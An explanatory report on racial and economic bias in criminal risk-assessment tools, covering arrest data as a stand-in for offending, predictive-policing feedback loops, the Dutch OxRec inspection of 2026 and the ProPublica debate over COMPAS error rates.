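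Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that this is a general problem, beginning with a simple model of behaviour, neighbourhood and arrest. Each person has a level of behaviour and a level of arrests in two periods, past and future, and lives in a neighbourhood with some level of police enforcement. In both periods:

behaviour = β × neighbourhood + other causes

arrests = α × neighbourhood + γ × behaviour + chance

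Here α is the direct effect of heavier enforcement on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and β is the link between neighbourhood and behaviour. δ is how far the other causes of a person's behaviour persist from one period to the next. All the variables are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

The researchers generated artificial data from this model and fitted two formulas to predict future arrests. The simple formula used past arrests alone, and the complex one used past arrests and neighbourhood. They set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β. The complex formula always predicted future arrests better, but it predicted future behaviour worse when β was small, meaning that people in heavily policed areas behaved much like everyone else. Solving the equations with these settings shows that adding neighbourhood improves predictions of behaviour only when β is above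 about 0.38, which means neighbourhood must be nearly as closely tied to behaviour as behaviour is to arrest.

#### The condition for leaving an input out

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then proved a rule that does not depend on this particular model. Adding an input will worsen predictions of offending if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is associated with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. The rule also covers an input that has no connection with offending. It assumes the formula is linear in the added input, meaning each additional unit changes the prediction by the same amount.

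In the model, neighbourhood meets this condition when β is zero. Among people with equal past arrests, its covariance with future behaviour (how far the two move together) is then −αγδ, or −0.064 with the settings above. Its covariance with future arrests is always positive.

An input always makes predictions of offending worse if its covariances with offending and arrest have opposite signs, but it can also do so when the signs match. The same theorem implies that an input makes these predictions worse if, among otherwise similar people, its covariance with offending is less than half its covariance with arrest. A weak but real connection between an area and crime is therefore not enough to justify using the area in a tool trained to predict arrests.

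The errors in arrest data matter because they follow a pattern that the formula can pick up. If arrests differed from offences only by noise unrelated to the inputs, the errors would not matter, and more information would generally help, as statisticians usually assume.

#### The test on felony arrests

To see what this means for a realistic tool, the researchers fitted the simple and complex formulas to real rearrests, using data on 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simple formula used age and the number of past arrests. The complex one also used whether the arrest was in a high-policing area, defined as a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

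Real reoffending was unknown, so they simulated it. Each person's chance of reoffending was the logistic function (the one that turns a total into a probability) of

−1 − 0.01 × age + 0.5 × past arrests + ρ × (1 if the arrest was in a high-policing area, 0 if not)

The number ρ is an assumption about the neighbourhood. Outside the high-policing areas, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending. Inside them, the chance is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5.

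The simple formula had the higher AUC for simulated reoffending when ρ was negative, and the complex formula did when ρ was positive and large enough. The test therefore cannot show whether this county should use the location of an arrest, because the answer depends on ρ, which nobody has observed. A district may have many arrests because police concentrate there, because more crime happens there, or both. The Seattle evidence makes a negative ρ plausible for drug offences, but there is no comparable reason to expect one for robbery.

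Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in health care, where a better measure of the true outcome exists. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending, which they use as a stand-in for medical need. A formula with 128 inputs about current health found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases than a 150-input formula that added past spending and demographic facts. The smaller formula also selected more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, made to protect privacy, but the researchers did not have to assume how need and spending were related.

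The practical advice is to leave out facts that predict arrest unless there is good reason to think they also predict offending. Most American tools, unlike OxRec, already leave out neighbourhood, but this does not solve the problem of earlier arrests. In the two-group example, a tool that ignores neighbourhood still produces average scores of 12.5% and 10.0%.

### Gaps in the data that can reverse the bias

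In the cases described so far, more bias in the justice system leads to higher scores for the people subject to it. Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that more bias can instead lower their scores when it affects whose outcomes get into the data.

Rambachan and Roth's main example is police searches. Suppose that half of the Black pedestrians in a city behave in a way that suggests a 30% chance of carrying something illegal, and the other half in a way that suggests 10%. Officers can see this behaviour, but the database doesn't record it. Unbiased officers search only the first half and find something 30% of the time. An algorithm fitted to those searches will predict 30% for Black pedestrians in general, which is too high. Biased officers search everyone and find something 20% of the time, so an algorithm fitted to their searches will predict 20%. More biased policing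 therefore lowers the predicted risk for Black people, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

Something similar could happen with bail. A judge who is harsher on Black defendants will release only those who seem especially safe, perhaps because they have a supportive family, which the data do not record. These defendants will be rearrested less often than other Black defendants with the same recorded facts would have been, so a tool fitted to their cases will understate the group's risk. Rambachan and Roth worked this out for hiring, where a biased manager hires only the strongest minority applicants, and the same logic applies to bail.

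The bias reverses if developers leave out the people whose outcomes are missing. If they instead count every missing outcome as a zero, the algorithm inherits the bias. With searches, that would mean treating everyone police did not search as carrying nothing. The algorithm also inherits the bias if developers train it to predict the officer's decision to search rather than what the search found.

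Rambachan and Roth illustrated these results with New York's stop-and-frisk data from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some searches to create artificial datasets with different degrees of bias against Black pedestrians, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm to represent unrecorded behaviour. As bias increased, an algorithm fitted only to the remaining searches put fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk, while the two alternative methods put more of them there.

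Rearrest data resemble the case that passes bias on. If a released person reoffends and police never find out, the database records no reoffending, in effect replacing a missing outcome with a zero. The same tool can therefore reflect both judges' bias in choosing whom to release, which may lower Black defendants' scores, and police bias in detecting offences, which raises them. The theory does not establish which effect is larger.

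The theorem on bias reversal also holds only under narrow conditions. The recorded outcome must be accurate for the people in the data, which rules out planted evidence and arrests that depend on race. The decision-maker must see something relevant that the data omit. The algorithm must also use race or have inputs that reveal it, since otherwise the gap between groups can widen or narrow. Even then, the theorem only compares more biased data with less biased data, so an algorithm could become more favourable to Black people as police bias grows and still overstate their risk.

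### Scores built on the policing of an earlier decade

Policing varies over time as well as from place to place, and developers have to use old cases because they need to know how those cases turned out. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a formula based on one generation is used to score the next. The data came from a study that had followed children from a representative sample of Chicago neighbourhoods since the 1990s, and included family background, self-control, neighbourhood conditions and official arrest records for 1,057 of them.

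The researchers fitted formulas to the people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict whether each would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. The predictions closely matched that generation's records. When the researchers applied the same formulas to people born in the mid-1990s, one with a few classic risk factors overpredicted arrest by about 89%, and one with 35 factors did so by about 56%. Adding a record of arrest at 17 or 18 reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

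The overprediction occurred in every racial group. With the classic risk factors, it was about 67% for Black participants and more than 100% for Latino participants and for white and other participants. An outdated formula is therefore a separate problem from racial bias. But Montana and colleagues point out that it could still add to racial inequality if inflated scores lead to detention and more contact with the justice system.

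Arrests in Chicago had fallen sharply between the two generations. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the difference about equally to changes in policing and changes in behaviour, with the later generation committing fewer crimes when young. Drug enforcement does not appear to explain much of the difference, since leaving out drug arrests barely changed the results.

Lowering all the scores by the same factor would not fully fix the formula, because the weights had changed too. Growing up in a poor family was associated with more arrests in the older generation but not in the younger one, although the evidence for this change was weak. The old formulas also ranked younger people less well. On average, only 53% of the younger people they placed in the riskiest quarter were also placed there by formulas fitted to the younger generation.

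The participants were a cross-section of Chicago's young people, not defendants, and courtroom tools usually predict over shorter periods and rely more on criminal history. The error for a real tool could be smaller, and it could reverse if arrests rise. But many tools go 10 or even 15 years without an update. New York City used a pretrial tool from 2003 until 2020, long enough for policing to change considerably.

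### When new arrests feed the next prediction

Updating a tool more often also carries a risk if earlier predictions have influenced the new data. The best-known work on this concerns patrol software. Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied the problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug crime records from Oakland, California. Two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city.

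Lum and Isaac fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold patrol software. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, and to low-income households at disproportionately high rates. Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. They added each day's extra crimes to the data for the next day's forecast, and the predicted gap in crime between the targeted areas and the rest kept growing.

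PredPol did not use its software to predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of drug use, and that the argument applies to any police records that misrepresent where crime happens. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use PredPol's predictions. It also describes research by the company's founders in Los Angeles, who found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests the software was no worse than the practice it replaced, but both could have relied on the same skewed records.

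*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically, using an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

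Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other. If the officer spends 90% of days in the second neighbourhood, it produces about ten times as many recorded crimes as the first (0.9 × 11% against 0.1 × 10%), although its crime rate is only a tenth higher. In the long run, the model sends the officer there every day. If the two crime rates are equal, the final split of patrols is random and depends on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start, so it can be uneven even though the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate.

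Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but do not remove it, because they enter the data regardless of where officers are. Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard a larger share of the crimes that police discover in places they visit more often. In the example, the system would ignore 90% of those in the second neighbourhood and 10% of those in the first, and the remaining records would reflect the true ratio of 11 to 10. In simulations with the Oakland data, this correction brought patrols close to the estimated pattern of drug use, whereas the uncorrected model sent every patrol to one area.

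Both studies model police deployment, so applying their findings to individual risk scores is an inference, which assumes that developers later train a new tool on arrest records made longer by the extra patrols. Ensign and colleagues say only that they believe recidivism tools may have some of the same problems, because reoffending can be observed only in people who leave prison.

The loop may not escalate in the same way. A high score can lead a judge to detain someone, and a person in jail cannot add a street arrest to the data. Developers also refit risk tools only every decade or so, while patrol software can update its forecasts daily. But closer supervision of people with high scores might strengthen the loop by exposing offences that would otherwise go unnoticed.

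A person's own score can change much sooner, because a new arrest can count as an input even if the tool is not refitted. Under the PSA, if police arrest someone who already has a pending charge, that charge raises the score before any court has decided whether it was justified.

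## How does poverty raise a person's score?

Some risk tools include questions about work, schooling, housing or money, and give higher scores to people who are worse off in these areas. Tools without such questions can still give poor people higher scores, because poverty makes people more likely to get a criminal record. The best-documented tool of the first kind is the Dutch tool OxRec. Its weights are public, and government inspectors have examined its software.

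### Questions about work, housing and money

The COMPAS questionnaire that ProPublica published in 2016 has 137 questions, including "How often do you have barely enough money to get by?" and "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?" Not every answer counts toward the scores for risk of reoffending. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score for violent reoffending combines age, age at first arrest, past violence, past noncompliance, and problems with work and education. Money troubles are measured on a separate scale of needs, which officials can use to plan supervision.

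The LSI-R has 54 items worth one point each. Ten concern education and employment, three concern housing and two concern money, compared with ten on criminal history. A man who is out of work, relies on social assistance and lives in a high-crime neighbourhood gets three points for those circumstances. Someone with three earlier convictions also gets three points on the items that count convictions.

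Statewatch reports that the OASys assessment in England and Wales has sections headed "accommodation", "education, training and employment" and "financial management and income". Its formulas for general and violent reoffending start from the OGRS score and add scores from parts of the questionnaire.

| Tool | Work and education | Housing | Money | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (questionnaire) | Job, skills, schooling | Regular address, recent moves | Trouble paying bills | Crime in the area |
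| LSI-R | Unemployment, school grade reached | Poor housing, three or more moves in a year | Financial problems, social assistance | High-crime area |
| OASys (formulas) | "Employability" | "Accommodation" | Not among the inputs Statewatch names | Not among the inputs Statewatch names |
| OxRec | Having a job, years of schooling | No | Income | Neighbourhood score |
| PSA | No | No | No | No |

Many of these answers come from the person being assessed, who may have a reason to withhold them. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner, told Statewatch that other prisoners had warned him about OASys, because talking too freely about "risk factors" could reduce the chance of parole. A prisoner with nowhere to live after release may therefore hide that from the staff who could help him find a home.

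### How poverty lengthens a criminal record

The PSA gives two people of the same age with the same record the same score, regardless of income. But the record depends partly on money. Police patrol poorer neighbourhoods more heavily, so an offence there is probably more likely to lead to an arrest, though the American comparisons of offending and arrest do not show how much more likely.

Poverty can also add to a person's record through unpaid fines. In some American states, a driver who cannot pay a speeding fine may lose his licence, and police can then arrest him for driving to work without one. Poverty can also make a defendant miss a court date. The PSA counts a missed date the same way whether the defendant fled or could not get time off work or find childcare.

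Defendants who cannot afford bail wait for trial in jail. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, compared defendants assigned more or less at random to stricter or more lenient bail judges. Detention made conviction more likely, mainly by increasing guilty pleas, and reduced defendants' later employment in formal jobs. Many tools count convictions toward a person's risk score, and some also count unemployment.

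Both routes can raise the same person's score. The invented tool from earlier gave a 24-year-old with three arrests and no job a 45% chance of reoffending. Suppose one of those arrests was for driving after he lost his licence over an unpaid fine. Without that arrest, and with a job, his total would be −1.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9, and his chance of reoffending would be 29%. Under OxRec's cut-offs for general reoffending, a 45% chance is labelled medium and a 29% chance is labelled low.

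### OxRec in the Netherlands

Four of OxRec's 13 inputs describe a person's economic position: schooling, work, income and the neighbourhood score. Income has five levels, from negative to high. The formula and its weights are public, but the probation service's software does not show staff the weights. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the inspectorate's report of February 2026, points out that staff therefore cannot tell which facts contributed most to a high score. A probation worker might see a 52% chance of reoffending for a man without knowing how much of it comes from his low income.

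#### Weights from Swedish prisons

OxRec's weights all come from data on people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch probation workers applied them to prisoners, convicted people who were not in prison, and suspects who had not yet been convicted.

Before the Dutch launch in 2018, the developers tested the formula on Dutch records from 2011 and 2012. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, yet reoffended less. The developers kept the Swedish weights, so nobody has established whether a low income should count as much for a Dutch suspect today as it did for a Swedish prisoner 20 years ago.

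Definitions also differed between the Swedish and Dutch data for 11 of the 13 inputs, and the developers thought this might be one reason why the tool predicted less well in the Netherlands. In the Swedish data, for example, a person counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch probation workers also counted volunteering and caring for children, so people who did these things but had no paid work benefited from a weight calculated for paid employment.

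#### What happened to migration background

The Dutch version of OxRec leaves out the question about migration background, but its formula still includes the weight for it. Everyone gets 30.75% of that weight because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background.

If the weight were 0.20 (an invented figure), the original formula would add 0.20 to the total of a person with a migration background and nothing to anyone else's. The Dutch version adds 0.0615 to every total, so the addition cannot change how people rank against each other.

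The inspectorate objected that this method suits an estimate for a whole population but causes errors in individual predictions. It said the proper way to remove an input is to refit the formula without it, since each weight depends on which other inputs are present. However, a formula refitted without migration background may give more weight to inputs that tend to go with it, such as neighbourhood, and so bring back part of its effect. Keeping the old weights avoids this, but it does not help a person who lives in a poorly scored neighbourhood partly because of ethnic segregation.

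#### Neighbourhood and income as proxies

In 2020, Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch professor, argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The probation service replied that OxRec had no question about ethnicity. The minister responsible told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status, not by race, ethnicity, religion or origin.

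Neither reply gave a reason why the score could not be a proxy for ethnicity. The minister also conceded the point about poverty by describing a tool that treats suspects differently according to their social and economic position.

The probation service's reply, written with one of OxRec's developers, also said that the neighbourhood score changed predictions by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, any ethnic bias from this input is probably small for most people, although a change of two percentage points is enough to turn a 49% chance, labelled medium, into a 51% chance, labelled high. The figure also weakens the case for keeping the input because, as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* notes, an input that hardly changes the predictions is unlikely to improve them much. There is no comparable figure for income.

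The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood and income probable proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, a public body may use them only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the tool and no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service had never compared OxRec's accuracy with and without them. The inspectorate concluded that the current use of the tool violated the ban on discrimination.

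That conclusion rests on the missing justification. The inspectorate found that these inputs could lead to discrimination but did not measure the effect, so it is unknown whether they raised the scores of people with a migration background, or by how much. The probation service had not tried to find out either in the five years after van Dijck's article.

#### Faults in the software

The inspectors also found programming errors that dated from the launch in 2018. OxRec has one formula for people who have been in prison and another for people who have not, and the software had swapped them. This overstated the risk of people who had not been in prison and understated the risk of those who had. The general formula also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which understated the risk of people with such problems.

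To estimate the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They scored each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did. For general reoffending, the risk label was too low in 14.4% of combinations and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, it was too low in 4.2% and too high in 1.7%. The percentage scores were always at least slightly wrong. For general reoffending, three-quarters were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the rest were too high, by an average of 6.2.

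The 21% is a share of possible combinations, each counted once, however rare it is among real people. The share of real cases with a wrong label could be higher or lower. A label counts as wrong if it differs from the one the intended formula would give, whether or not the person went on to reoffend. The intended formula included migration background and severe mental illness, both of which the Dutch version leaves out. Some of the measured error therefore comes from the decision not to score people by their origin, which the inspectorate does not want to reverse.

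These faults are separate from the poverty inputs. They lowered more risk labels than they raised, and the simulation does not show whether they affected poor people more than others.

#### How much the score mattered

OxRec was part of a longer assessment called RISC. A probation worker first looked into nine areas of a person's life, including housing, finances and how the person spent the day. The worker then filled in OxRec, saw the result and gave a final judgement. Poverty could therefore count twice, first in the worker's assessment and again in the OxRec score, which was meant to check that assessment.

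In 2023 and 2024, the worker's final judgement matched OxRec's label in 78% of cases. Workers and OxRec relied on much of the same information, so this does not prove that workers followed the tool. But there are signs that OxRec influenced them. VU Amsterdam researchers, whose study the inspectorate cites, found that the OxRec score and criminal history had the most effect on the final judgement, though they did not consider OxRec decisive. Staff heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss. Some of the five workers the inspectors interviewed said OxRec could decide their judgement when they were in doubt, while others stressed that they could depart from it.

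The result also reached the courts. Every advisory report included the OxRec percentages and labels, and the inspectors found 97 published court rulings that referred to the tool. They did not examine whether the tool had changed anyone's sentence.

#### The pause and what followed

The inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026. The pause came with the government's policy response to the report, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). In it, state secretary Rutte wrote that the service would investigate whether the neighbourhood and income inputs were discriminatory, and that the aim was to bring OxRec back once all improvements were in place.

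In the meantime, probation workers still estimate the risk of reoffending, but a colleague, rather than OxRec, checks their estimate. They also still use RISC, so housing and finances remain part of their advice to judges.

Some members of parliament asked why the service had not stopped sooner. Rutte's successor, Claudia van Bruggen, answered on 4 March that the service had needed time to prepare new working methods (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). She regretted the errors but said it was impossible to establish afterwards whether they had changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct the human judgement behind it. That is true of individual cases, but if the service has kept people's answers, it could still recalculate their old scores and count how many had the wrong label.

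Other questions came from a member of parliament who worried that the service would discard useful predictors for fear of discrimination. In her reply, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend’* (2026), van Bruggen agreed that neighbourhood, income and education are statistically related to reoffending, and that ignoring them could make estimates less realistic. She said the service would remove an input only if it led to an unjustified distinction between groups. She knew of no case where an algorithm's mistake had demonstrably led to a harsher punishment.

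The Algorithm Register entry, last changed on 16 February 2026, lists OxRec as "in development", with a new validation on Dutch data under way. The government expected to report to parliament in autumn 2026, but by early December there was no sign of that report or of OxRec's return.

### Should a score count poverty at all?

Sonja Starr, an American law professor, made the best-known case against such inputs in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014). She argues that a tool that counts unemployment or a bad neighbourhood against people punishes them for who they are instead of what they did. She relies partly on *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court refused to let a state treat a man as dangerous merely because he was poor and could not pay his fine. The court reasoned that this would be little more than punishing a person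 for his poverty.

Starr also doubts that the scores help judges much. They describe group averages and are imprecise about individuals. A judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how much a longer sentence would change a person's risk, but the scores estimate only the risk itself. A jobless man with a high score may be no less likely to reoffend after two years in prison than after one.

The Dutch criminologist Gwen van Eijk argues in *Socioeconomic Marginality in Sentencing* (2017) that tools of this kind have a built-in bias against marginalised people, and that using them in sentencing reproduces social inequality over time. Dobbie and colleagues' finding that detention reduces employment fits her argument. A person who goes to jail partly because he has no job will find it harder to get one, and his next score will reflect that.

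Defenders reply that these facts do predict reoffending, and that a tool without them makes a different kind of mistake. Suppose that among people with the same criminal record, 36% of the jobless and 20% of those in work reoffend, and that the two groups are equally large. A tool that uses employment status gives them scores of 36% and 20%. A tool that leaves it out gives everyone 28%, which is too low for the jobless and too high for those in work. Van Bruggen told parliament that men and women also reoffend at different rates, and that taking such differences into account can be justified if there are good grounds.

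The strength of this defence depends on what "reoffend" means in the data. If police catch a larger share of offenders in poor areas, part of the difference between 36% and 20% reflects policing. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that an input can then improve predictions of arrest while worsening predictions of offending. Van Bruggen's statement that neighbourhood and income are related to reoffending does not address this, because the studies behind such statements generally count recorded reoffending.

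Another defence, beyond accuracy, is that these tools can identify problems that can be changed. A probation service cannot undo a past conviction, but it can help someone find work or a place to live. Don Andrews and James Bonta, the Canadian psychologists who developed the LSI-R, call such problems needs and argue that dealing with them reduces reoffending. On this view, a tool that ignores unemployment would overlook people who could benefit from help. The British prison and probation service likewise describes OASys as a way to target interventions.

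This defence is convincing when a score is used to offer support that people can refuse. It does not justify a longer sentence, and Starr and van Eijk are mainly concerned with punishment. The same score is often used for both support and punishment, though. OxRec's result goes into a report that may recommend treatment, but the prosecutor and the judge also read that report, and it can affect whether someone goes to prison. In an experiment, a risk score made American judges more likely to send a poor defendant to prison and less likely to send a richer one.

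COMPAS already has separate scales for risk and needs, so a tool could record money and housing problems for probation staff without adding them to the score a judge sees. Leaving them out could make the score less accurate, and the size of the loss would have to be measured. For OxRec, the probation service could do much of this by refitting the formula, with and without income and neighbourhood, to the data it has collected since 2018.

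## Did COMPAS wrongly label Black defendants high risk more often, and is that unfair?

It did by ProPublica's measure. In Broward County, Florida, 45% of the Black defendants who had no new arrest within two years had received a medium or high score from COMPAS, compared with 23% of the white defendants with no new arrest. Researchers who reject ProPublica's conclusion found nearly the same gap when they recounted the cases. They object that medium and high scores were right about equally often for both groups, which they consider the proper test of bias.

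Both sides' figures are correct. When two groups have different rearrest rates, no realistic tool can pass both tests. The gap in false positives alone is therefore weak evidence that the formula is unfair. But the defence also has a weakness, because it assumes that rearrest measures reoffending equally well for both groups.

### How ProPublica counted the errors

Angwin and colleagues opened their 2016 article with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS rated her high risk. A 41-year-old white man had shoplifted some tools, and COMPAS rated him low risk, although he had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, only the man had reoffended. Two cases show little about a formula that scored thousands of people, so the charge of bias depends on the statistics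 in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

The journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They matched people to court records by name and date of birth, which produced errors in just under 4% of the cases they checked. Defendants counted as reoffending if they were arrested for a new crime within two years, not including traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. After the journalists removed people without enough follow-up, 7,214 remained.

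COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as "higher-risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in them than in low scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk label, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
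| Low-risk label, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk label, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

When COMPAS was wrong, it tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white defendants. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, it labeled 805 higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.8%. For white defendants, the rate was 23.5% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest whom COMPAS had labeled low risk, was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

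The choice of cut-off does not explain the gap in false positive rates. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger gap in relative terms. The separate COMPAS score for violence had a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. That score was also much less reliable, since only about 20% of the people it labeled higher risk were arrested for a new violent crime.

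Criminal history explains only part of the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova (2017) found in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. The gap also appeared among people charged with misdemeanours and among people with few priors. She did not adjust for most of the topics in the COMPAS questionnaire, so answers about matters such as work or schooling could explain the remaining gap.

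### The reply from Northpointe and others

ProPublica had calculated what share of people with no new arrest had a higher-risk label. Northpointe's researchers instead calculated what share of people with a higher-risk label had a new arrest, which statisticians call the positive predictive value (PPV). In ProPublica's table, the PPV is 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854), so the label was, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

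Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had made COMPAS look less accurate by using different samples for different analyses. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that one of its methods accounts for time and can include people with a shorter follow-up, while the others cannot. The dispute has little bearing on the comparison between races, because the error rates come from a single sample.

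In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a more detailed defence of COMPAS, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. COMPAS was not their product, although Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, which had built a different risk tool. They used 5,278 of ProPublica's cases to test whether COMPAS was calibrated between Black and white defendants.

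| COMPAS label | New arrest, Black defendants | New arrest, white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Black and white defendants have similar rearrest rates at every score level. Flores and colleagues found that adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve predictions of a new arrest. The AUC was nearly equal, at 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. The researchers concluded that Black defendants had higher average scores because they had higher rearrest rates, and that a difference in averages is not bias.

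Some of their other objections are weaker. One is that Northpointe designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was using it on those defendants, so this is more a criticism of the county's use of the scale than of the false positive count. They also object to merging the medium and high labels. But their own tables show a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants either way, at 42% versus 22% with the labels merged and 14% versus 5% with only "high" counted.

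Their criticism of one of ProPublica's regressions is stronger. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently across racial groups, but it based this on a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of more than 10,000. But the finding about false positives does not depend on that regression.

A tool calibrated by race may not be calibrated by other traits, such as sex. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men labeled high risk reoffended within two years, compared with only 47.5% of women. By the calibration standard that COMPAS's defenders use, the tool overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offers a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

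### A mistake in ProPublica's data

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Barenstein plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment and found an error that both sides had missed. ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped the people assessed after that date who had no new arrest, but it had kept the 998 who had one. As a result, everyone from the last nine months of the data was a reoffender.

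Removing those 998 people lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on the racial comparison depends on the measure.

| | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51.4% | 39.4% | 42.8% | 30.2% |
| PPV (higher-risk labels that proved right) | 63.0% | 59.1% | 54.6% | 48.6% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 27.9% | 48.8% |
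| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. Correcting the error cannot change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, whom the error did not affect. It barely changes the false negative rates, because the 998 extra reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders.

The correction also lowers the figures that Northpointe relied on. Of the defendants labeled higher risk, only 54.6% of Black defendants and 48.6% of white defendants were arrested again. The difference between the groups widens from about 4 percentage points to 6. The label is still more reliable for Black defendants, so the correction doesn't support the claim that it was less reliable for them.

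Barenstein did not accuse Northpointe of making the same mistake when it built COMPAS. The error matters more for research, because ProPublica's files became a standard test set. Other researchers have used them to compare COMPAS with lay people's guesses, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reanalysed them in 2026 to estimate how much accuracy a tool loses when it is made fairer.

### Why both sides can be right

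Chouldechova showed that one equation links the two sides' measures. For each group, it relates the base rate (p), the PPV, the false negative rate (FNR) and the false positive rate (FPR).

Take a group of N people. The number with a new arrest is pN. The tool gives a higher-risk label to all of them except the share it misses, so

correct higher-risk labels = pN × (1 − FNR)

For every correct higher-risk label there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. If the PPV is 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong labels for every 60 correct ones. This gives

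wrong higher-risk labels = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate is the number of wrong higher-risk labels divided by the number of people with no new arrest, which is (1 − p)N. The N cancels, leaving

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is an identity, so it holds for any tool and any group. With ProPublica's original figures it gives:

Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

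White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

If the higher-risk label has the same PPV for two groups with different rearrest rates (p), the groups' false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The only exceptions are a label that is never wrong and one that is never right, and no tool in use comes close to never being wrong. A company that makes its label equally reliable for both groups will therefore produce a difference in at least one error rate, whether or not it intends to.

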